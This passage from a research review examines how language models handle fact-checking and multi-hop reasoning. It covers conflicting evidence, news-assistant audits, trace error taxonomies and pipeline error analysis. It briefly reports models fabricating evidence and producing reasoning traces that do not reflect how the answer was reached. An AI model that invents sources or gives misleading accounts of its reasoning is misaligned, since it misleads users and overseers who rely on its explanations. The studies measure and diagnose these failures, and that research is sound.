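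These results also help explain the low F1 scores in the competitions, where a system can recognise conflicting claims and still score low because such claims are rare. With good evidence and a full definition, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly labelled 61.3% of the conflicting claims and wrongly applied the label to 9% of the supported or refuted ones. The 2025 test set had 17 conflicting claims and 941 supported or refuted ones, so the same rates would produce about ten correct uses of the label and 85 wrong ones, giving an F1 of only about 0.19.

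### Whether the models notice the conflict

Xu next tested whether the models had failed to detect the conflict or had detected it and picked a side anyway. In a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both important support and important refutation. The model also had to quote a passage for each.

Two of the four models failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they often denied a conflict they had reported earlier. Of the other two, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively.

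These models could usually find the opposing evidence when asked for it. Xu concludes that they detect the conflict but don't act on it, and adds that the second question may have pointed them to the conflict.

The models may also have taken both sides into account and rated one much stronger. The paper's opening example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Three older models, voting as a panel, answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. That is an error under AVeriTeC's rules, but many human fact-checkers would probably give the same verdict and mention the exception in the text.

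Three of the four models had a lower override rate when they had to list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29.3% to 18.0%, or 17 fewer overrides. But it also wrongly labeled 11 more claims "conflicting" when the evidence was all on one side, so much of the gain came from using that label more freely.

Voting didn't solve the problem either. In 13 of the older panel's 27 overrides with complete votes, one of the three models had not picked a side and the other two outvoted it. When the panel instead returned "conflicting" if any one model did, its override rate fell from 18.7% to 10.0%, but its accuracy on supported and refuted claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

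### Whether conflict is the cause

On VitaminC-Mixed, three of the four models picked a side more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted, and the fourth did so equally often. If conflict were the cause, the models should have picked a side much less often when evidence was missing. Xu infers that they avoid both verdicts that don't take a side, whether the evidence is conflicting or missing.

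On AVeriTeC, all four models picked a side more often under conflict, but with only 35 claims in the comparison group, the confidence intervals overlap for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. In VitaminC-Mixed, many conflicts come from an article before and after an update, so following the newer version can be correct. Conflict may therefore make some models more likely to pick a side. But a general reluctance to answer "it's unclear" explains more of the data, and a study that measured only conflicting claims could not have detected it.

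One possible explanation, which Xu mentions but doesn't test, is that training and benchmarks reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. But not all models show this reluctance. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on news claims for which the evidence arrives over time, and the more capable ones recognised that early claims were not yet verifiable.

All of Xu's rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which a small human check failed to confirm. Two people reviewed 20 claims and decided for each whether a verdict should preserve the conflict. One chose three claims and the other chose two different ones, so they agreed only on the 15 that both rejected. That 75% agreement is slightly below the 78% expected by chance at those rates, which gives a kappa of about −0.14. A separate reading of the same claims found that nine had no definite truth condition,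 for example because they lacked a date or used a word like "unfair". Xu stopped the check after this trial round and presents none of the rates as confirmed by humans.

The results also depended on which company hosted the model. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two providers with the same prompt and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. The override rate was 48.3% with one provider and 38.8% with the other, so a ten-point gap between two models in the table may mean very little.

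### Audits of deployed assistants

The tests above control what the model reads, but a commercial assistant answers questions about the news using whatever its search finds. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to examine such answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected the answers in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them.

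The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria:

- Accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations.
- Sourcing: whether the cited source supports the claim.
- Separation of opinion from fact.
- Editorialisation, meaning added words that imply a view the source doesn't express.
- Context: whether a reader who isn't an expert gets enough information and enough of the relevant perspectives.

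Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue, significant or minor. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20% and context problems 14%. These figures overlap because some answers had more than one kind of problem. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants.

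In one example from the report, Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It relied on a satirical Radio France segment and presented it as fact. It also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The evaluators coded this one answer as having problems of sourcing, tone, opinion, context and quotation. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit has finer categories, such as invented links, wrong attribution of syndicated articles and an over-confident tone.

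None of the five criteria covers conflict between sources, but the questions that caused the most problems suggest that it mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, as did 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Pages reporting a death toll become outdated as it rises, and people disagree about Orbán. These correspond to two of Cattan and colleagues' categories. The link is only suggestive because the questions also differ in how much detail a good answer needs.

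The audit can't show why an answer was wrong. Suppose an assistant gives an old death toll for the earthquake. Its search may have returned only old articles, the model may have used an old article when newer ones were also returned, or it may have used none of them and relied on its training data. The journalists saw only the answer and its links, so all three would count as the same accuracy problem. Similarly, an answer that leaves out one side of a dispute loses marks for context, and so does one that only lacks background.

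The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. This suits a broadcaster studying how assistants use its journalism, but most users don't ask this way. An assistant that couldn't reach the requested source might be more likely to cite it wrongly, which would inflate the rate of sourcing errors. The raters also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were asked to use, so they were well placed to spot misattribution but perhaps not neutral about it.

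Changes over time are just as hard to explain. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37%. Better models, better search or differences between the two rounds could account for the drop. Assistants also refused fewer questions in the second round (0.5%, down from 3%), so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable.

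The assistants in the audit date from mid-2025, and their developers have since replaced the underlying models. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. If later rounds also recorded the pages each assistant retrieved, auditors could at least tell whether it had found the right evidence before answering.

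## Reading the reasoning traces of multi-hop question answering

A model's reasoning trace lets researchers check which documents it used, in what order, and where it went wrong. The journalists who audited news assistants couldn't do this because they saw only the answers and their links. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav and colleagues checked traces for multi-hop questions by hand and sorted them by comparing the steps a model took with the steps the question required.

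### Counting hops

Yadav and colleagues count one hop for each different document the model takes evidence from, so going back to a document doesn't add a hop. They compare the number of hops in the trace with the number the question requires and check whether each hop is correct.

One of their questions is whether the directors of the films "FAQ: Frequently Asked Questions" and "The Big Money" come from the same country. Answering it requires four documents, two that name the directors, Carlos Atanes and John Paddy Carstairs, and two that give their nationalities, Spanish and British. The table applies the seven categories to this question, with invented examples.

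| Category | Number of hops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct hops | As required | The model uses the four documents and no others |
| Partially correct hops | As required | It uses four documents, but one is about a different Carstairs |
| Fully correct but incomplete | Too few | It finds both directors and one nationality, then guesses |
| Partially correct and incomplete | Too few | It finds both directors, looks up the wrong Carstairs, then guesses |
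| Trailing irrelevance | Too many | It uses the four documents, then reads about another film |
| Early irrelevance | Too many | It reads about another film before looking up the nationalities |
| Question misinterpretation | Any | It compares the countries where the films are set |

Annotators also apply two yes-or-no markers. Coverage records whether the model found every document it needed. Overthinking records whether the model wasted effort within the required documents, either by dwelling on unhelpful details or by checking the same fact more than twice. Unlike an extra document, which affects the category, repetition affects only the overthinking marker.

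Suppose a model writes this trace:

1. Atanes directed "FAQ".
2. Carstairs directed "The Big Money".
3. Another document describes a different film by Carstairs.
4. Atanes is Spanish.
5. Carstairs was British, and the dates in the document show how long he lived.
6. Checking again, Atanes is Spanish.
7. The answer is no.

The trace uses five documents, one too many, and the unnecessary one comes before the required steps are complete, so the category is early irrelevance. Coverage is complete. The overthinking marker applies because the length of Carstairs's life is irrelevant to the question. The single return to Atanes would not have been enough by itself. If step 3 had come after step 5, the category would have been trailing irrelevance.

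### From four labels to ten, then seven

The first version had four labels: effective, underthinking, overthinking and faulty. Annotators had trouble telling a concise trace from one that skipped steps, and a long, wrong trace could be either overthinking or faulty. Without a definition of a step, they also struggled to locate the error, and they ended up using "faulty" for almost anything.

The second version had ten categories, based on the number of hops, whether they were correct, and whether the final answer was right. These categories overlapped in new ways. If a model invented a fact early on, annotators could reasonably choose early irrelevance, an incomplete chain or a misunderstood question. They also found it hard to distinguish a valid shortcut from bad logic.

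In the final version, Yadav and colleagues tied each hop to a different document and moved repetition into the overthinking marker. They also recorded the correctness of the answer separately, which let them merge two pairs of categories. They dropped the category for responses with no reasoning. Annotators agreed more often after these changes.

The ten-category version had one label for a correct chain followed by a wrong answer and another for a correct answer reached by a shortcut. In the simpler scheme, a reader can find these cases only by combining the category with the separate record of whether the answer was right.

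### What the annotators found

Yadav and colleagues sampled 240 questions from three datasets and gave them to six models. Two were DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning models from early 2025. The other four were smaller Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Annotators labelled the 1,440 responses. The researchers report keeping 1,080 after removing questions whose answers were missing from the supplied documents. But their overthinking percentages are consistent with 203 questions per model, or 1,218 responses, so it's unclear how many responses some results include.

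| Dataset | Documents supplied | Hops required | Overthinking, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10 | 2 or 4 | 19.1%, 41.2% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 2 | 12.0%, 41.3% |
| MuSiQue | 20 | 2 to 4 | 36.7%, 61.7% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models produced fully correct chains about 80% of the time and answered almost every question correctly. On MuSiQue, which is designed to prevent shortcuts, the larger models produced fully correct chains 45–65% of the time. Extra hops were the most common fault overall and were especially frequent on HotpotQA. Claude had the highest accuracy on all three datasets.

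Difficulty depended on more than the number of hops. Questions like the one about the two directors require four documents, yet 94–100% of the chains for that type were fully correct. Models did worst on questions that leave a relationship unstated. One asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, and the documents state only that he was the father of Krishna Shah, who was the father of Rudra Shah. For this type, even the two best models produced fully correct chains only 50–55% of the time. The director questions spell out what to look up and compare, which may explain why they were easier. Song, Liu and colleagues criticize most multi-hop benchmarks for revealing the reasoning path in the question's wording.

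### Correct answers from imperfect chains

Yadav and colleagues conclude that correct answers come "almost exclusively" from fully correct chains, but their results don't support this for every model. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy but a much lower rate of fully correct chains. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but has fully correct chains for only 50, at least 30 of its correct answers must come from imperfect chains. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in HotpotQA, where extra hops were common but accuracy stayed high.

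Fully correct chains were also the most common category in much of the data, so they would supply most of the correct answers even if small faults did not lower accuracy. A better test is to compare how often each category leads to a correct answer.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a more recent estimate for science questions. It records the first false statement, if any, in each of 237 traces from three frontier models. Of the 154 traces with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained an error. The hop scheme defines faults more broadly and also excludes a trace from the fully correct category if the model merely reads an unnecessary document.

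The finding that early irrelevance does more harm than trailing irrelevance is also weaker than it looks. A trace counts as having trailing irrelevance only if the model has already completed every required step. Traces with early irrelevance can have missing or incorrect steps, so they would lead to more wrong answers even if timing made no difference. Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by inserting the same irrelevant step early in some traces and late in others.

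### Whether overthinking causes wrong answers

Yadav and colleagues report that on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, overthinking almost always led to a wrong answer. This can't be right for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy was close to perfect. Even the model that overthought least did so in 19.1% of its traces, so if nearly all of those had ended in wrong answers, its accuracy could not have been much above 81%. The results may instead mean that most of the few wrong answers came from traces that showed overthinking.

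Overthinking could also be a symptom of difficulty, because a hard question can produce both a long trace and a wrong answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each trace after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if the model reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. If the model kept the right answer, the remaining steps were verbose but harmless.

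Most of the tests used questions about images. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, harmful overthinking occurred on 6.6–14.2% of questions, depending on the model. It also occurred in language-only tests. Shortening the traces reduced wasted text but did not prevent the harmful cases.

The measure probably overstates how often models abandon a solution, because it counts a correct answer at any point, including a lucky guess. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation, since harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This is reasonable evidence, although the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty.

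Longer reasoning can help when a model has to ignore irrelevant documents. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, only two of which were relevant. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1 8B answered 40.5% of questions correctly when given just the two relevant documents, but an average of 23.3% when given all 18. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did at least as well with the irrelevant documents as without them. On the study's other dataset, thinking mode used about six times as many output tokens as the ordinary mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant documents may prompt a thinking model to check its work more carefully.

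They also tested why ordinary models failed. When the prompt identified the two relevant documents, accuracy rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points for questions with those documents near the end of the context. This suggests that many failures come from overlooking evidence, but the instruction also makes the rest of the task easier because the model has fewer documents to consider. The hop categories can't separate these explanations, since a trace is missing the same hop whether the model overlooked the document or didn't realise it needed it.

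### What happens in longer chains

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced fully correct chains for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. This decline is steeper than it would be if each hop had the same chance of success and errors were independent. In that case, 53% over two hops would imply 73% per hop, giving 39% over three hops and 28% over four. Longer questions may have harder individual steps. They also give the model more opportunities to read an unnecessary document, which is enough to stop a chain from counting as fully correct.

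The samples are very small. The percentages are consistent with 30 two-hop, 19 three-hop and 11 four-hop questions, in which case 9% is a single response. The fall from two hops to three is fairly convincing, but the difference between 16% and 9% means almost nothing. The same caution applies to the finding that 45% of Claude's four-hop traces had early irrelevance, which would be five of 11 traces.

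Later work supports the general pattern. In *SupportChain* (2026), a system made several attempts at each MuSiQue question, and all of them failed on 27.7% of questions overall and 52.4% of four-hop questions. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) studies other multi-step tasks and attributes most of the decline to a few types of error that become more frequent with length, while the rest change little. This fits the large share of early irrelevance in the four-hop traces, although the tasks and categories differ.

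When a system searches for its own documents, some of the decline comes from the search. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checked whether the retrieved passages contained the fact needed at each hop. The passages contained it for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops, because it is hard to search for a person or place that the model hasn't yet identified. Yadav and colleagues supplied the documents, so search errors can't explain their results.

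*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a hand classification of 100 wrong MuSiQue answers. Errors in combining facts made up 13% of the failures on two-hop questions, 11% on three-hop and 10% on four-hop. Models can fail more often on questions with more hops without reasoning errors making up a larger share of the failures.

### Extra hops when sources may disagree

The datasets that Yadav and colleagues used contain distractors, which are documents that don't help answer the question, but no planted contradictions. Their results show how irrelevant documents distract models. Models probably have the same problem with conflicting evidence, where they also have to decide which documents matter. The rate of extra hops is a less useful measure of error there, because checking another source is often sensible when sources may disagree.

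If step 3 in the worked trace had used a second biography to confirm Atanes's nationality, the annotators would still have counted an unnecessary hop, because the required path has only four documents. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) uses a definition that suits conflicting evidence better, counting a step as necessary if it helps reach a solution or rules out an alternative. By that standard, a second biography is useful if it helps eliminate a wrong nationality, but repeating the check without new evidence is still wasteful.

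Li and colleagues planted contradictions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue in the experiment described earlier, in which they replaced a passage after a model had written its trace. This table shows how Qwen3-14B responded on HotpotQA.

| What the model did | Followed the new passage | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from its old trace | 14.1% | 76.8 |
| Continued, with an instruction to verify the trace | 12.9% | 77.0 |
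| Reasoned again from the new passage | 86.6% | 145.4 |

Reasoning a second time nearly doubled the amount of text, and much of it may have repeated earlier steps. A rule that penalises repetition would discourage the one approach that worked here. The instruction to verify produced almost no extra text, so the model probably did little checking.

Distractors also make conflicts harder to resolve. When gpt-oss-20b received the old trace and the new passage as a fresh request, it followed the new passage in 62.1% of MuSiQue conflicts. When the request also included the original distractors, the rate fell to 41.3%. A model that does badly on ordinary multi-hop questions because of irrelevant text may therefore have trouble correcting outdated conclusions too.

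### Unfaithful conclusions

A model's answer usually depends heavily on the end of its trace. When Li and colleagues kept only the final line of the trace for two Qwen3 models, accuracy stayed within 2.0 points of the full-trace result. Sometimes, though, the final answer contradicts, ignores or only partly reflects the trace, which Lu and colleagues call an unfaithful conclusion. In their simplest example, a model correctly derives x = 5 and then answers x = 7.

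Unfaithful conclusions are one of eight error types that Lu and colleagues describe in models solving computational puzzles. Others include skipping part of the problem, repeating earlier attempts and relying on outdated information. The unfaithful conclusion they observed is milder than the example about x. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many ways to make 24 from four numbers, but when asked to summarise its attempts, it listed only a few. Lu and colleagues suggest that models lack training in summarising their reasoning and give too much weight to recent text. They didn't test these explanations or measure how common the error was.

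Incomplete conclusions matter particularly when sources disagree. If a trace includes different years from two documents and no reason to prefer either, an answer that gives only one year resolves the conflict unfaithfully, even though it contradicts no single step. *Beg to Differ* (2025) has one category for traces that end with several possible answers and no clear preference, and another for traces with contradictory facts. The hop scheme has no equivalent for either category.

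*Knowing When to Ask* has the closest available count of how often a model reasons correctly and then contradicts itself. Seven of the 100 wrong answers were "commit errors", where the model had the correct context but gave the wrong answer. Some of these could be misreadings of the context, so the count doesn't show how often models contradict their own correct reasoning.

A mismatch between the trace and the final answer can also be a correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that gave correct final answers after receiving corrupted reasoning. Some did so even when the experimenters removed the question and left only the corrupted trace, so they weren't just ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. Although the answer was right, someone who relied on the trace would have got a false account of how to reach it.

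Comparing a trace's written conclusion with the model's answer can miss other mismatches. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a Qwen model's trace endorsed option C at one step, while an estimate of the answer it was heading towards gave option B a probability of 0.72. The paper also describes traces that continue with logically valid steps after the model appears to have settled on its answer. Such a trace could have correct hops and a conclusion that matches the answer without showing how the model reached that answer.

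### Sixteen failures in root-cause analysis

When cloud software breaks, one fault can trigger alerts in many connected components. Finding the original fault, known as root-cause analysis, is another multi-hop task. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on this task in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. In two of the three set-ups, the models acted as agents, using tools to explore a map of the system. In the third, they received all the information at once.

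The researchers developed their categories from 30 outputs, then refined them over seven rounds of 20 outputs each. The resulting taxonomy has 16 types of failure in three groups.

| Group | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites alerts or records that don't exist |
| General | Temporal misordering | Puts a cause after its effect |
| General | Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link without support |
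| General | Evidential insufficiency | Bases a diagnosis on weak evidence |
| General | Anchoring bias | Settles on one explanation too early |
| General | Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy |
| General | Internal contradiction | Makes incompatible statements |
| Task-specific | Metric interpretation error | Misreads what a measurement means |
| Task-specific | Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom |
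| Task-specific | Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence against that copy |
| Task-specific | Arbitrary evidence selection | Chooses evidence without sensible priorities |
| Procedural | Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts |
| Procedural | Simulation or role confusion | Treats an imagined tool result as real |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Goes round in circles of guesswork |
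| Procedural | Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats its plans without progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates |

GPT-5 labelled the failures in 3,073 traces, and the researchers compared how often the diagnosis was correct with and without each failure. If 12% of traces with a failure and 30% of traces without it had correct diagnoses, the risk difference would be −18 percentage points and the relative risk would be 0.4. Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update belief had the strongest negative associations. For each of these four, the rate of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower in traces with the failure than in traces without it, and at least 45% lower in relative terms.

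These figures don't show that each failure caused the wrong diagnosis. Traces contained about five failures on average, and a hard case or a weak model could produce both more failures and more wrong answers. Two failures, confused provenance and evidential insufficiency, were associated with correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that every response contain three hypotheses. A response counted as correct if any hypothesis was right, and as having a failure if any hypothesis contained one, so the same response could count as correct because of its first hypothesis and as having a failure because of its third.

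The root-cause scheme is more useful than hop counts for studying conflicting evidence. A model may read every required document but keep an early conclusion after a later document contradicts it. Its trace would then have the expected number of hops and complete coverage, though an annotator using the hop scheme might mark one hop as incorrect. With the 16 types, the annotator could record a failure to update belief, which identifies the point where the model should have revised its conclusion.

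## Sorting and locating errors in fact-checking

The root-cause categories describe what a model does wrong in its reasoning, but most fact-checking systems contain more than a model. A search component finds passages, another component chooses which to include in the prompt, and a program may check the verdict before anyone sees it. Some researchers sort faulty explanations by type of error, while others look for the component where the verdict went wrong.

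### Seven kinds of faulty explanation

For *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,435 Chinese news claims, about half of them false, from websites that debunk rumours. Eleven models each judged 2,000 claims and explained their verdicts. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with the websites' evidence, found flaws in 4,891, and sorted those into seven categories.

| Category | What is wrong | Example | Share |
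|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Invents its grounds | Cites unnamed "reputable media outlets" | 34.8% |
| Factual inconsistency | Contradicts a known fact | China will host the 2026 World Cup | 27.4% |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | Speculates from a broad premise | Technology is advancing quickly, so a new battery lasts ten times longer | 14.6% |
| Under-informativeness | Is too cautious to be useful | There is no conclusive evidence that a daily apple is healthy | 9.2% |
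| Context inconsistency | Misreads the claim | Overlooks the condition "in the case of bacterial infection" in a claim about antibiotics | 7.4% |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts itself | Ronaldo played for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, a total of 8 years | 6.4% |
| Instruction inconsistency | Ignores the task | A reply unrelated to fact-checking | 0.1% |

Fabricated facts were the most common error. One false claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that the story was true and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, but the police had found that no such case existed.

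This ranking probably depends on the task. The models judged the claims from memory, so a model with no information about an event had to either report that gap or make something up. Good search results would probably reduce invented evidence, but they would also give the model more real evidence to misread. None of the seven categories covers disagreement between sources.

Of the 4,891 flawed explanations that Guo and colleagues counted, 4,463 (91.2%) accompanied a wrong verdict and 428 (8.8%) a correct one. They instead report these percentages as the shares of wrong and correct verdicts that came with a flawed explanation. If the models got about three-quarters of the 22,000 verdicts right, fewer than 3% of the correct verdicts had a flawed explanation.

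When the researchers took claims that had led to errors and rephrased them as questions, GPT-4o fabricated facts in only 14% of cases. This suggests that models fabricate partly because they go along with whatever a claim asserts. But the researchers had chosen claims on which models had already failed, so some of the answers would probably have improved on a second attempt even with the original wording.

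### Numbers with the wrong scope

A number can be accurate and still mislead if a model applies it to the wrong year, group or unit. Smink (2026), in *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning*, calls this a numerical scoping error and distinguishes three types:

- Extractive: the model misapplies a number from the evidence. A source stated that Democrats had sponsored 16% of the bills the House passed. The model wrote that only 16% of the Democrats' bills were substantive.
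- Extrapolative: the model combines numbers that don't belong together. To check how many people US police shot dead between April 2020 and April 2021, it added a figure for all of 2020 to one for all of 2021.
- Parametric: the model takes a number from memory and ignores its date. It rejected a claim that Congress had 278 Republicans because it remembered 254, without asking which Congress the claim was about.

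These errors can lead a model to identify a conflict that doesn't exist. In the police example, the evidence gives 1,021 deaths for 2020 and implies roughly 1,168 for 2021. Both figures can be true, but they appear contradictory if the model confuses the years.

One annotator read 38 fact-checking traces from a model with 7 billion parameters and found scoping errors in 17 (44.7%). The annotator judged that the error had contributed to a wrong answer in six of those 17 (35.3%), though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%. Those six are 16% of all the traces. On questions about financial reports, 11 of 41 traces had scoping errors, which contributed to a wrong answer in nine of the 11. The difference makes sense because financial questions usually need an exact number, while a verdict of "true" or "false" can still be correct when the model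 gets a number wrong.

Smink also built an automatic detector, in which an LLM judge checks the scope of each number and estimates its weight in the answer. The detector flags a trace of n numbers when a wrongly scoped number has at least 1/(2n) of the total weight, or half of an equal share. The system then generated several traces per question, discarded the flagged ones and chose from the rest. This made scoping errors rarer but improved accuracy only modestly. Scoping errors may cause fewer wrong answers than their frequency suggests, and the detector may also have discarded the wrong traces, since it agreed only moderately with the human annotator.

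### Tracing evidence through a system

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* follows the evidence from the collection to the verdict. Its system works in five steps:

1. Retrieval finds up to 40 candidate passages for a query.
2. Search control decides whether to search again, and for what.
3. Selection picks at most eight passages, shortened if necessary, for the judge to read.
4. The judge, here the model that decides the verdict, labels each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives a verdict.
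5. A program validates that verdict against the judge's own labels.

The researchers ran this system with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 claims from AVeriTeC and 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, whose claims are based on Wikipedia. They first searched small stores that contained only the annotators' evidence, so that nearly any search would find it. They then searched the full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia.

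The table shows the validation rules and their effects with the small stores. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information".

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts replaced | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | "Supported" or "refuted" needs a passage that the judge labelled the same way, with confidence of at least 0.6 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | "Supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
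| Conflict declaration | Passages that point in opposite directions require a "conflicting" verdict, and that verdict requires passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution review | If the claim has a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

The conflict rule didn't lower accuracy here, because all five verdicts it replaced were already wrong. But it can't produce the verdict it requires. If the judge labels one passage as supporting and another as refuting and then answers "supported", the program detects the disagreement and reports "not enough information", which would make the user think that evidence was missing. The system got none of the six conflicting AVeriTeC claims right, though six claims are too few to show that the rule was the cause.

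The attribution review did the most damage. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared". It also reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because the program mistook "states" for a verb. Together, the rules reduced correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A system that always answered "refuted" would have gotten 66 right.

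### Errors at each stage

For the 228 claims with annotated evidence, the researchers recorded where the system first lost that evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of it | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of it | 0 | 28 |
| Selection dropped some of it | 2 | 3 |
| A component failed to complete its task | 4 | 2 |
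| The judge received all of it, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small stores, the judge had nearly always received the evidence. With the full collections, most errors occurred when evidence was missing, but its absence did not necessarily cause them, because another page may contain the same facts. The system correctly judged 23 of 60 AVeriTeC claims for which the collection lacked a cited page.

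For AVeriTeC, "all of it" also means something different in each column. In the small stores, it means every answer the annotators wrote. In the full collections, it means at least one passage from every page they cited, and that passage may not be the relevant one.

The table leaves out the 65 Wikipedia claims with the gold label "not enough information", and nearly all of the fall in accuracy on Wikipedia came from them. The system got 49 of them right with the small stores but only 14 with the full collection. Once the system could find pages on the subject, the judge usually ruled the claim supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether those pages justified the verdicts, so some of these errors may be due to faulty gold labels.

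More elaborate searching helped little. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches made about nine model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, a difference within the margin of error. With the small stores, a method that answered each sub-question before asking the next lost 14 to 23 points. Part of that loss came from the scoring, which counted a claim as failed if any intermediate step failed, even when the judge still gave a verdict.

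### One claim under both approaches

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned the annotated sentence, which describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The judge labelled the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but then put "supported" in the verdict field. Under the stance rule, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information" because there was no supporting passage behind it.

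An annotator using the CANDY categories would probably label the judge's full reply a logical inconsistency. If they saw only the final answer, they would more likely choose under-informativeness, because the system withheld a verdict despite clear evidence, but neither label identifies the validation rule.

Tracing the claim shows two places to intervene. The judge filled in the wrong verdict, and the program could only withhold it, although the passage labels contained enough information to correct it. In all five cases of this kind in the main test, taking the verdict from the passage labels would have given the right answer. It would also have done so in 19 of 27 similar cases when the researchers tried ten judge models on another set of evidence packets.

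The approaches differ most on answers of "not enough information". With the small stores, the system gave this answer to 33 claims whose gold label was "supported" or "refuted" and for which the judge had complete evidence. Sorted by final answer, all 33 look too cautious, but the saved replies show that the judge abstained on 15 and that a rule overrode its verdict on the other 18. Rewriting the judge's instructions might help with the 15, but most of the 18 need better rules.

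Knowing which component failed is not enough to determine the repair either. In one of its 15 abstentions, the judge failed to calculate a percentage from two counts. In another, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. The gold label is "refuted", but a film can be both. Both errors occurred at the judgement stage, but fixing the first requires a more capable judge, while the second may require a better label.

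### Holding the evidence fixed

In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search and gave every system the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. These passages combined the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. They varied the model size and the number of roles.

The most elaborate arrangement, the Tribunal, has two proposers that quote evidence for or against the claim, one of which looks specifically for counter-evidence. A program checks that each quotation exists. An auditor that isn't told which side a quotation is meant to support decides what it establishes. The program accepts a finding if the auditor and the proposer agree and no further rule blocks it, then derives the verdict from the accepted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts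 as "not enough information".

| System | Correct, of 300 claims | Correct, of the 45 conflicting claims |
|---|---|---|
| One 9B judge | 186 | 7 |
| Majority vote of five 9B readings | 196 | 6 |
| Tribunal with 9B models | 164 | 0 |
| One 27B judge | 156 | 1 |
| Tribunal with 27B models | 156 | 0 |

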